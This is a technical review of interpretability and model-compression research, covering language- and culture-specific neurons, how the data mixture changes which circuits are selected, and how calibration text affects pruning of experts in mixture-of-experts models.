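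Removing random neurons changed the ratings by as much as 0.26, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The Chinese neurons' lead of 0.28 on the half-Chinese mixture is therefore more convincing than the Japanese neurons' lead of 0.13 on the half-Japanese one. The number of neurons also matters, as the three largest sets (Spanish, Indonesian and French, with over 6,000 neurons each) have the three largest effects when the languages have equal shares.

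Each language's rating fell most when its own neurons were removed, but removing those neurons sometimes lowered another language's rating even more. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the rating by 1.62 in French and 1.50 in Spanish, and removing the Japanese neurons lowered it slightly more in Chinese than in Japanese. These differences are within the noise, and Japanese answers had less room to fall because their original rating was only 2.86. Still, removing the Spanish neurons from a product with no Spanish users could seriously damage its French.

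The published table has no column for English, so it can't be used to calculate the average effect for a product whose users write mostly in English. But the table shows only positive effects from removing language-specific neurons, so the average effect of removing any set would be positive for any mixture of these six languages.

The effect of amplifying language-specific neurons can change sign with the language of the text. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports that in Gemma2 9B, perplexity fell modestly for most languages when their own neurons were amplified, but tended to rise in the other languages. Whether amplification helps on average can therefore depend on how much of the text is in the chosen language.

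### Culture and script

A language label may stand for something else that varies with language, such as culture. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) applied the entropy method to texts about the customs, values and knowledge of six cultures. They then discarded any neuron that the method also selected for the language associated with the culture. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. In Llama-3.1-8B, setting only these to zero raised perplexity about 76% as much as setting all the culture neurons to zero. Perplexity rose mainly on texts about the same culture.

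Namazifard and Galke conclude that culture is to a considerable extent separable from language. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the effects differ between groups of texts. Each of the six cultures corresponds to a language, so the two labels change together. The selection also uses a 1% cutoff, so a neuron that narrowly misses it for the Persian language can still count as a neuron for Persian culture alone. Texts in English about Persian customs, and texts in Persian about English customs, would separate the two labels. If Namazifard and Galke are right, removing the Persian culture neurons should harm performance more on the texts about Persian customs.

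In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used the entropy method to select neurons for the same sentences written in their native script and in Latin letters. The Jaccard overlap between the two sets was usually below 0.3 in Llama-3.2-1B. The neurons for the Latin versions also had almost no overlap with those for English. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the selection less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap between the sets selected before and after shuffling was often above 0.7.

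"Hindi" may therefore be too coarse an input type. Ablation results from Devanagari text may not hold for Hindi written in Latin letters. The overlaps only suggest this, however, because they compare which neurons are active, not how much damage removing them does.

Verma and colleagues also ablated neurons, with results that are harder to interpret. When they set to zero the neurons that shuffling left unchanged, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.12 for English and 2.79 for Hindi. They appear to have selected a separate set of neurons for each language, so these figures do not show how the effect of a single set depends on language. In another test, they replaced the outputs of neurons found only for native-script Hindi with those neurons' average outputs on English text. This multiplied perplexity by 0.31 in Llama-3.2-1B but by 7.74 in Llama-3-8B. They attribute the fall in the smaller model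 to its switching into English. If they measured perplexity on Hindi text, this explanation is incomplete, because a switch into English should make Hindi text harder to predict.

### Whole blocks and single neurons

Li and Subramani compared components of different sizes on the same tasks, including addition, logic puzzles, two-name sentences and science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every component with a fast approximation and called the top 10% the circuit for that prompt. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, and once with single neurons.

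The table shows two results across five models. Reuse is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more a model's accuracy on a task drops after ablating that task's circuit than after ablating another task's.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Average specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

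The same attention heads and blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but they are also the same for nearly every task. Few neurons recur, but ablating those that do harms their own task far more than the others. A second scoring method gave a similar contrast. Reuse was 78.4% for heads and blocks and 4.5% for neurons, and the gap between the accuracy lost on a component's own task and on other tasks was 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 points for neurons. However, ablating the neurons for two-name sentences left accuracy on that task unchanged. Some heads and blocks were also specific to addition, and ablating them removed 95% of the accuracy on addition but 25% on other tasks.

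The small number of large components explains part of the contrast. Gemma 2 2B has 234 of them (208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks), so a circuit with 10% of them contains 23. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up at least 93.5% of the tasks' circuits under the main scoring method. If a single prompt's circuit is similar, it contains about 22 of the 26 blocks, and any two such circuits share at least 18. Ablating that many blocks would probably ruin performance on every task, leaving accuracy too close to its floor to reveal a specificity gap.

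Changing the scoring method can also alter a circuit more than changing the task does. For heads and MLP blocks, the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that the main method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

These results suggest that smaller components tend to have stronger interactions with input type. The neurons in an MLP block can specialise in different inputs while the block as a whole affects all inputs equally. Suppose a block has ten neurons, and ablating each one raises the loss by 1.0 on a different one of ten input types and has no effect on the others. If the effects add up, ablating the whole block raises the loss by 1.0 on every type. The block then has no interaction, and its average effect is the same on any mixture of types, while each neuron's average effect equals its own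 type's share of the mixture. A block's lack of interaction is therefore weak evidence about its neurons.

Measuring single neurons also takes more data. A neuron that raises the loss by 1.0 on 2% of a task's prompts has an average effect of only 0.02, and a small sample may contain none of the prompts where it matters. Large components are easier to measure, and their results are more likely to hold across a task's prompts, but they may reveal little about what distinguishes that task from others.

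## Circuits selected from averaged scores

Most researchers looking for a circuit score every connection between components on each prompt, average each connection's scores over the dataset, and keep the connections with the largest averages. Because each connection is either kept or dropped, the circuit changes in jumps as the mixture of input types changes, even though the averages change smoothly.

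### How one percentage point can replace a circuit

Suppose a circuit can include only one of heads A and B, and the researcher ablates the other. Head A has the larger average effect only when repeated text makes up more than a sixth of the dataset.

| Share of repeated text | Average effect of A | Average effect of B | Head kept | Damage on repeated text | Damage on prose | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
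| 16% | 0.404 | 0.416 | B | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.404 |
| 17% | 0.423 | 0.417 | A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.417 |

Adding one percentage point of repeated text to the mixture replaces the entire circuit. The average damage barely changes because the two heads are almost tied at this mixture, but the damage on repeated text falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the damage on prose rises from 0.1 to 0.4. A researcher who checks the circuit only on the full dataset would miss these changes.

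Suppose the circuit can include only two of the three heads, and the researcher ranks them by the absolute value of their average scores, as is common. The circuit contains heads B and C if repeated text makes up less than 3.7% of the dataset, A and B between 3.7% and 85.7%, and A and C above that. It can therefore stay the same over a wide range of mixtures and then change abruptly. Head C drops out in the middle range because its opposite effects on the two types of text partly cancel.

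A real circuit has many such thresholds, because each of its connections can cross the cut-off at a different mixture. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, so a circuit with 5% of them has about 1,600. Sampling noise can also push connections across the cut-off, as in Méloux and colleagues' resampling experiments.

A better score can reduce this instability. The usual fast approximation multiplies the change in a connection's activation between the original prompt and an altered one by the output's sensitivity to that connection, averaged along the path between the two prompts. Wu and colleagues move between the prompts in small steps and weight the sensitivity at each step by how much the activation changed in that step. Circuits selected with their score from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with each other at least as much as circuits selected with the usual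 score, and sometimes more.

### Circuits from a mixture of two tasks

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao deliberately mixed pairs of tasks. The four tasks were the two-name task, addition, recalling which object is in which box, and continuing a repeated sequence of names. For each pair, they found one circuit from each task alone and one from an even mixture, using 600 prompts each time and keeping the top 5% of connections.

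The table gives each circuit's faithfulness on new prompts from each task, for two of the pairs. A negative score means the circuit does worse than the model with every connection ablated.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Llama-3.1-8B: addition | Llama-3.1-8B: boxes | GPT-2 small: two names | GPT-2 small: sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task only | 0.92 | −0.17 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Second task only | 0.12 | 0.60 | −0.47 | 0.60 |
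| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Each single-task circuit did badly on the other task, but the mixed circuit was at least as faithful to both tasks as the dedicated circuits. Under the main scoring method, every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks across all ten combinations of model and task pair. Single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 when the researchers ablated each connection directly instead of approximating its effect. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a dataset involves only one mechanism.

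The mixing effect was absent in two of the nine task pairs tested with a cruder approximation, both in Llama. For boxes and two names, the box circuit scored 0.49 on the two-name task, close to the dedicated circuit's 0.51, so the two tasks barely had separate circuits to mix. For addition and boxes, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes, where the dedicated circuit scored 0.49.

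About 73% of the circuit's connections also belonged to the box circuit, and only 51% belonged to the addition circuit, so its failure on boxes can't be explained by addition connections having larger scores and crowding out those for boxes. With the main scoring method, the mixed circuit shared only 43% of its connections with the addition circuit but was just as faithful to addition as that circuit. The number of shared connections is therefore a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same job.

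Across every model, method and mixture, between 88% and 99% of a mixed circuit's connections belonged to at least one of the single-task circuits. The mixed circuit always included some connections unique to each task.

Rai, Geva and Yao also varied the mixture in steps of 10 percentage points. In GPT-2, they combined two-name prompts with repeated sequences and divided each circuit's two-name score by that of the dedicated circuit. This ratio was −0.75 with no two-name prompts, 0.88 when they made up 30% of the data, and about 1 at 40%. A circuit can therefore include nearly all the connections needed for a prompt type that makes up a substantial minority of the data.

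The steps are too coarse to show what happens to a prompt type that makes up 1% or 5% of the data. Such a type is probably at greater risk, and a circuit's failure on it would be easy to miss. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 0.90 on 95% of prompts and zero on the rest, and the behaviour is equally strong on both, its overall faithfulness is still 0.855.

### Variants of a single task

Researchers are unlikely to mix addition with box recall by accident, but a model can also process prompts for the same task in different ways. Rai, Geva and Yao wrote 32 variants of their four tasks, for example with three names instead of two, or with "Person X" in place of a name. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on variants that differed from the original one in one respect.

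A transfer counted as a failure if the borrowed circuit's faithfulness was lower than the dedicated circuit's by more than resampling the test prompts could explain. This threshold ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points.

| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 21 | 3 (14%) | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 101 | 28 (28%) | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 (60%) | 2 | 0 |
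| Repeated sequences | 9 | 9 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 (32%) | 86 | 7 |

The overall rate of two-way transfer is an average weighted by the number of pairs in each task. Box recall accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the overall rate is close to the rate for that task. If each task counted equally, the rate would be about half.

The seven pairs in which each circuit failed on the other's prompts are the best evidence for different mechanisms. These include the name and letter circuits in all three models. In box recall, the three such pairs each consist of a question about the last of eight boxes and a question about an earlier one. The shortfalls ranged from 53.8 points down to 5.9, which was barely above the noise floor.

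One-way transfer is harder to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, the two may partly overlap, or one of the circuits may just be poor. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for box prompts with full stops scored only 0.45 on its own prompts and 0.53 on prompts with commas. The comma circuit scored 1.10 on its own prompts and 1.07 on those with full stops. These results give no reason to think that the model handles full stops differently from commas.

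The criterion also penalises only shortfalls, so a circuit that overshoots the full model passes. The Qwen circuit for lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, almost twice the full model's behaviour, and this counted as a successful transfer.

Another problem is that the noise floor accounts for sampling variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. Circuits found from two halves of the same variant's prompts had a Jaccard overlap of 0.58. The median overlap between variants was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Most variants' circuits therefore differed from each other only slightly more than circuits found from two samples of one variant's prompts. The overlap between halves was probably lower than it would have been with full-sized samples, because each half contained fewer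 prompts.

### Grouping prompts before finding circuits

Rai, Geva and Yao propose dividing the prompts into groups and finding a circuit for each group. In the version they tested, they score every connection on each prompt and list the connections that account for 99% of the prompt's total score. They compress each list to 20 numbers and use a standard clustering algorithm to group the prompts, without giving it labels for the tasks or variants.

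When the prompts came from separate tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. The circuit from each cluster was faithful on new prompts from its own task and scored close to zero on most other tasks. Circuits from random groups of prompts, matched to the clusters in size, worked on all the tasks.

Clustering was less successful within a task. The automatic rule for choosing the number of clusters typically gave about ten when there were only two or three variants, so the researchers supplied the correct number. Given that number, the algorithm largely separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer both ways. Different clusters' circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two of the seven for random splits. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting at random.

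The method therefore finds large differences, but researchers can't yet rely on it to find smaller ones when they don't know how many variants a dataset contains. Rai, Geva and Yao treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms and leave open how to assign a new prompt to a cluster.

### Different circuits for different templates

Wu and colleagues found even less overlap between some sentence templates. They identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Circuits also varied with the template in Pythia-160M and on the other tasks.

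They conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal". People can express a task in an unlimited number of ways, so a circuit that covers every template in a dataset may not cover a new template. For the same reason, they doubt that intervening on a task circuit can reliably control a model. In one of their tests, a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt encouraged singular verbs on another.

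They also tested a possible remedy, training models with most of their weights set to zero. Earlier researchers had found that such models have smaller task circuits, perhaps because the models merge their methods for different templates. In the sparser models, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount. The increase may therefore come from components that serve many purposes.

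Apart from the failed intervention, the evidence for different circuits is that they overlap little, which doesn't show that a circuit from one template would fail on another. Some of the differences are probably real, though. In "The book from the teachers", the model has to carry information about "book", the noun that determines the verb's form, past another noun. A circuit for "The books", where that noun is the last word, doesn't need the connections that do this.

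### Different circuits that do the same job

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task and template fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model sees five words, a sixth, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a control set that followed natural frequencies. They extracted three circuits for each of these five conditions in five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

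The method removes connections one at a time if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. Connections near the threshold may be either kept or removed, like components near the cutoff in a ranking. In Pythia-1.4B, the average overlap was 0.385 between two circuits from the same band and 0.366 between two from different bands. This gap is small but statistically reliable, and the other models had similar ones. Only 15% of the connections that appeared in any Pythia-1.4B circuit appeared in all five conditions. Someone who looked only at the circuits' structure might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

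The circuits nevertheless worked almost equally well on all bands. In Pythia-1.4B, average accuracy was 88% on a circuit's own band and 86% on the others, and the gap was at most about three percentage points in every model. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three conditions recovered almost all of a full circuit's accuracy. The researchers also copied the internal state from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In these four models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, and using two prompts from the same band made almost no difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function phantom specialization.

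They also report that connections specific to one band helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. In every model, however, the gain on a band's own prompts equals the entire gap between the connections common to all conditions and the full circuit. The connections labeled specific therefore seem to include many that several bands share. The figure is less informative than it sounds, because shared connections would help each of those bands.

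The circuits transferred broadly between word-frequency bands, but some transferred better than others. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of prompts with common words right, while circuits from the two more common bands got only 71.7% of prompts with rare words right. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, the circuits again transferred broadly, but the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

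A null result is convincing only if the method could have found a difference. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by the first token of the prompt. Under one rule, the model copies a token from the prompt. Under the other, it gives an answer it memorized in training, using only the first token and a query token. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules.

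The method detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly between samples. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect completely separate mechanisms, but this control doesn't show that it would detect partially separate ones.

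Small differences between frequency bands remain possible. The smallest advantage on a circuit's own band that the test had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The test did detect advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points. The researchers attribute these to resample ablation because they disappeared under zero ablation, but zero ablation left the three largest models close to chance, so there was little accuracy left to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, although it was not statistically significant. The circuits also keep or remove each connection at all token positions at once, so they can't show specialization by position.

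### Why these results are compatible

A network can have several connections that carry the same information. If two connections are duplicates and a circuit can include only one, a tiny difference in their average scores decides which one stays. Circuits selected on two datasets can therefore share no connections and still work equally well on both. Heads A and B are not duplicates, because replacing one with the other shifts the damage from one type of text to the other.

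The table compares overlap with transfer. The rows on word frequency and on copying come from Bayat Makou and colleagues, and the other rows come from Rai, Geva and Yao.

| Difference between the prompts | Model | Overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or three numbers to add | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | Both ways |
| First or last of eight boxes | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | Neither way |
| Names or letters | GPT-2 small | 0.30 | Neither way |
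| Rare or common words | Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | Good, but better from rare to common |
| Copying or a memorized answer | Small transformers | 0.21 | Neither way |

Overlap depends on circuit size and method, so the first two rows, which share both, are the safest to compare. The circuits for adding two and three numbers overlapped less than the circuits for the first and last boxes, but only the addition circuits worked on each other's prompts.

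The studies also differ because Wu and colleagues varied the template rather than word frequency. A model can copy rare and common words by the same steps but may need different steps for a new template, so the results on word frequency don't show that Wu and colleagues' templates share a mechanism.

### Looking for the worst prompts

Testing circuits on known input types can miss a type nobody has thought of. An earlier approach was to look for individual prompts on which a circuit fails, and *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied it to three published circuits. Two were from GPT-2 small, one for the two-name task and one for completing a span of years. The third was from a small transformer that predicts the next parameter in a Python docstring, the text that describes what a function does.

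They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others, which supplied the replacement values for everything outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit. The last column gives the mean divergence when the replacement prompt was more like the original, for example by having the same place and object, as in the research that found the circuits.

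| Task | Mean divergence | Largest divergence | Mean with matched replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 |
| Docstrings | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 |
| Years | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 |

The year circuit performed best, and its most likely answer matched the model's even on its ten worst pairs. The two-name circuit failed on ordinary sentences. Six of its ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But the other four involved a basketball, and half of the ten used the same replacement prompt, so these pairs alone aren't enough to identify a type of input on which the circuit fails. Matching the replacements removed most of the average divergence, but the worst two-name pair was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

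They also calculated that 1,282 independent samples are enough for the 96th percentile of the measured divergences to have a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 95th percentile. This gives a likely upper bound on the circuit's divergence for 95% of inputs, but a rare type of input could fall entirely within the other 5%. Researchers can still read the worst prompts to find types of input on which the circuit may fail, then test it on new prompts of those types.

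### Testing every circuit on every input type

Before concluding that two input types use different mechanisms, a researcher should evaluate each type's circuit on both types. If there is room for one of heads A and B, a researcher would select A on repeated text and B on prose, with these results:

| Circuit found on | Increase in loss on repeated text | Increase in loss on prose |
|---|---|---|
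| Repeated text (keeps A) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Prose (keeps B) | 2.0 | 0.1 |

The borrowed circuit is worse than the dedicated one by 1.5 on repeated text and by 0.3 on prose. If the heads were duplicates, the two rows would be the same, so the circuits differ in what they do as well as in which heads they contain.

Real circuits for different types need to differ more than circuits from separate samples of the same type. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions per condition, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. The circuits should be the same size, so that a larger one doesn't transfer better just because it contains more of the model. Exceeding the full model's performance should count as an error, just as falling short of it does.

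The evaluation should also keep only the connections that the method selected. Many researchers instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which could make almost any circuit appear to transfer. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all conditions, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points.

If only one circuit fails on the other's prompts, the researcher should check whether it works well on its own prompts. If each fails on the other's prompts, that is stronger evidence that the mechanisms differ, especially if the failures recur across extractions. These extra tests take little compute compared with extracting the 75 circuits, which took about 736 hours of GPU time, because testing an existing circuit on another input type only requires running the model on more prompts.

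## Layers and experts removed on the basis of a calibration set

Engineers shrink language models by running a sample of text, called a calibration set, through the model and removing the parts that score lowest. An unsuitable mix of inputs makes the result of an ablation study misleading, but in a calibration set it makes the resulting model worse, by an amount that can be measured with ordinary benchmarks.

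### How engineers choose which experts to remove

In most layers of a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks a few of the layer's experts for each token. It gives every expert a number, keeps the k highest and turns those into weights that sum to one. The output of the layer is

y = Σ_i g_i A_i,

where A_i is the output of expert i and g_i is its weight, which is zero for every expert the router didn't pick. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-21B has 64 of these experts in each of 27 layers and uses six per token. All 64 still have to be in memory, so removing half of them cuts the memory needed to load the model from 40.7 to 21.7 gigabytes.

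Routing makes interactions likely. If the router sends mostly code to an expert, removing that expert has little direct effect on other text. For code, the router has to pick a substitute from the remaining experts, and the damage depends on how good the substitute is.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AIMER*, compare several ways to score experts. The simplest is frequency, the number of calibration tokens that the router sends to an expert. A method called REAP instead averages the size of the expert's weighted output over the tokens it receives:

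s_i = (1/n_i) Σ_t g_i(t) ‖A_i(t)‖,

where n_i is the number of those tokens. Neither score measures the damage from removing the expert. Both are cheap substitutes for an ablation, and the engineer removes a fixed fraction of the experts in each layer, starting with the lowest scores.

A rare type of input affects the two scores very differently. Suppose a specialist expert receives 20% of code tokens and 1% of other tokens, and its weighted output has an average size of 3 on code tokens and 1 on others. A generalist receives 10% of all tokens, and its weighted output has an average size of 2.

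| Share of code | Specialist, frequency | Generalist, frequency | Specialist, REAP | Generalist, REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 1.95% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 5.75% | 10% | 2.74 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 10.5% | 10% | 2.90 | 2.00 |

Frequency ranks the specialist above the generalist once code makes up about 47% of the calibration set, while REAP does so at about 5%. REAP weights each input type by its share of the set multiplied by the rate at which the router sends it to the expert, so even a little code largely determines the specialist's score. With no code, both methods rank the specialist below the generalist.

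### Calibrating on web text, code or both

Liu and colleagues used REAP to remove experts from ERNIE and from Qwen3-30B, which has 128 experts per layer. They calibrated on C4 (a corpus of web pages), a set of coding instructions, and two mixtures, using about 4.2 million tokens each time. The code score averages results on two sets of programming tests, and the multiple-choice score averages results on eight benchmarks.

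| Calibration text | ERNIE, half removed: code | ERNIE, half removed: multiple choice | ERNIE, quarter removed: code | Qwen3, half removed: code | Qwen3, half removed: multiple choice | Qwen3, quarter removed: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts removed | 0.557 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.619 | 0.737 | 0.619 |
| Web text only | 0.012 | 0.592 | 0.126 | 0.046 | 0.628 | 0.589 |
| One part code, three parts web | 0.301 | 0.598 | 0.501 | 0.547 | 0.670 | 0.602 |
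| Half of each | 0.434 | 0.586 | 0.520 | 0.545 | 0.666 | 0.625 |
| Code only | 0.457 | 0.577 | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.596 | 0.617 |

After half of its experts were removed, ERNIE could barely program if the experts had been chosen by calibration on web text, but it kept most of its programming ability if the calibration set was code. This difference would not have been visible from the multiple-choice score alone, which stayed between 0.577 and 0.598 and was slightly higher with web text than with code.

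Multiple-choice tests also understate damage because guessing earns points. When a different method removed half of Qwen3's experts, the model scored zero on code and almost zero on maths, but still scored 0.342 on multiple choice. The useful range of Qwen3's multiple-choice score is therefore roughly 0.34 to 0.74.

Liu and colleagues also removed experts at random, and for ERNIE this harmed code less than using REAP calibrated on web text. With half the experts removed, the code score was 0.116 after random removal and 0.012 after REAP. With a quarter removed, the scores were 0.416 and 0.126. REAP removes the experts that contribute least on the calibration text, and for web pages these seem to include many that matter for code. For Qwen3, random removal gave slightly lower code scores than REAP at both levels.

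A type of input can provide most of its benefit without a large share of the calibration set. With ERNIE and half of its experts removed, a set that was one-quarter code gave 65% of the gain in code score that came from calibrating on code alone. The figure was 92% both for ERNIE with a quarter removed and for Qwen3 with half removed. If the gain were proportional to the share of code, it would have been 25% in each case. Rai, Geva and Yao saw a similar curve when they mixed two tasks to find a circuit. But ERNIE's code score of 0.301 shows that a quarter isn't always enough, and Liu and colleagues tried no smaller share, so their results don't show what 1% or 5% would do.

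The best calibration set depends on what users will ask. Suppose every request to a product is either a coding task or a multiple-choice question, and a point on either test is worth the same. With half of ERNIE's experts removed, calibrating on code alone beats calibrating on web text once coding tasks exceed 3.3% of requests. The mixture with a quarter code beats web text at any share because it scores higher on both tests. It is the best of the four options up to about 8% coding tasks, the even mixture is best between about 8% and 28%, and code alone is best above that. The 8% and 28% thresholds depend on differences of about 0.01 in multiple-choice scores, so they may be mostly noise.

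Liu and colleagues avoid choosing a calibration set by scoring experts without any data. Their score, called AIMER, is the average absolute value of an expert's weights divided by their root mean square. They remove the experts with the highest scores, whose weights are the most evenly spread. Across five models, AIMER had or tied for the best average rank, but the calibrated methods it was compared with used only web text. When a quarter of REAP's calibration data was code, REAP did better than AIMER on ERNIE at code (0.301 against 0.163) and creative writing, and matched it on multiple choice. On Qwen3, AIMER was better at creative writing and worse at code.

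Removing experts can damage some tasks more than others even when the method scores the experts without calibration data. After one such method, AIMER, removed half of ERNIE's experts, the model kept 83% of its multiple-choice score but only 29% of its code score.

### Calibrating on the task that matters

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OMP-MoE*, choose the experts in a layer together instead of ranking each one alone. They record the layer's output on the calibration text, then add one expert at a time, always the one that brings the sum of the chosen experts' outputs closest to the original. If R is the part of the output still missing and V_e is the weighted output of expert e, adding that expert reduces the squared error by

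2⟨R, V_e⟩ − ‖V_e‖².

This accounts for what the experts already chosen can do, which scoring each expert separately can't. But it still minimises the error only on the calibration text.

Half of Qwen3's experts were removed, and the model was tested on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The intact model scored 0.891. The smaller model scored 0.531 after calibration on Wikipedia articles and 0.898 after calibration on maths text, a difference of 0.367. With the same maths text, REAP and another method scored 0.895 and 0.888, both within 0.010 of the first method's score. After calibration on code, the smaller model solved 0.896 of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 0.933 for the intact model.

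These results show how well a model can keep one skill but not how much its other skills decline, because Li and colleagues did not report how the models calibrated on maths and code performed on other tasks. In Liu and colleagues' table, Qwen3 scored 0.032 lower on multiple choice when calibrated on code alone than when calibrated on web text, and 0.074 lower than when calibrated on the mixture that was a quarter code.

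Calibrating on general text doesn't always harm maths, either. When REAP removed half of Qwen3's experts after calibration on C4, the model's GSM8K score fell only from 0.923 to 0.895 and its score on a harder set of maths problems didn't fall, but its code score was 0.046. Liu and colleagues used a later version of Qwen3 and about 16 times as much calibration text as Li and colleagues, so any of several differences could explain why maths scores held up in one case and not in the other. An engineer can't assume that pruning will harm both maths and code just because both are rare in general text.

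An average over benchmarks can hide the effect of calibration as well. Li and colleagues found that calibrating on four times as much Wikipedia text barely changed the average score on eight general benchmarks, from 0.643 to 0.638. But the score on MMLU rose from 0.605 to 0.698, while the score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 0.533 to 0.486.

### Where the calibration text made little difference

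In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. They searched for the subset of experts that best reproduced each layer's output. They used only 64 calibration sequences by default, and using more brought no consistent improvement.

The smaller models were tested on exam questions in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. With a moderate number of experts removed, calibration on English text worked about as well as calibration on text in the language of the test. When more experts were removed, scores fell faster with English calibration than with calibration in the test language.

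They also compared three kinds of calibration text. The private corpus is in Traditional Chinese and covers 26 subject areas.

| Calibration text | MathQA | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experts removed | 0.365 | 0.563 | 0.464 |
| Competition maths | 0.408 | 0.585 | 0.497 |
| Web text (C4) | 0.389 | 0.617 | 0.503 |
| Private corpus | 0.405 | 0.611 | 0.508 |

The diverse corpora did at least as well on average as text resembling one of the tests. Calibration on maths gave the best result on MathQA, a test of maths word problems, and the worst of the three on MMLU, which hints at an interaction between calibration set and test. But the differences are small, and a Chinese corpus worked well for tests in English.

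All three smaller models beat the intact one, which is odd if the removed experts were useful. The test format may partly explain this. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b scores 72% on MMLU in its usual chat format but 49% when continuing plain text. If a test format can lower an intact model's score that much, small gains after pruning are weak evidence that the experts were redundant.

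Salim and colleagues also conclude that they could remove about half of the experts before performance fell below that of the intact model. Li and colleagues tried the same selection method on gpt-oss-20b with Wikipedia text. Their results agree fairly well with those of Salim and colleagues for light pruning but are much worse for heavy pruning. The MMLU score fell from 0.566 to 0.547 when they removed a quarter of the experts, and to 0.367 when they removed half.

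Kim and colleagues turned Qwen3 into an ordinary model without a router. Their best version kept eight of the 128 experts in each layer and joined them into a single MLP block. They then trained this version on 300 million tokens to imitate the original. Changing the domain of the calibration text moved the final average on five benchmarks by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points. The best and worst methods of scoring experts were 5.7 points apart, averaged over five ways of merging the chosen experts.

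The best of these small models scored 43.4%, and a model of the same shape that started from random weights scored 30.2% after the same training. Starting from well-chosen experts therefore added about 13 points. The choice of calibration domain accounted for 1.0 to 1.6 of those points, or roughly a tenth, which is modest but less negligible than it seems on a 100-point scale.

### What could reconcile these results

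The amount removed explains part of the disagreement. For Qwen3, calibrating on code instead of web text raised the code score by 0.028 with a quarter of the experts removed and by 0.544 with half removed. Both results use the same model, method and calibration sets, so they are stronger evidence than a comparison between papers. When a model has more experts than it needs, any reasonable calibration set keeps the important ones. But the amount that can be removed safely depends on the model, since ERNIE lost most of its code score with only a quarter of its experts removed.

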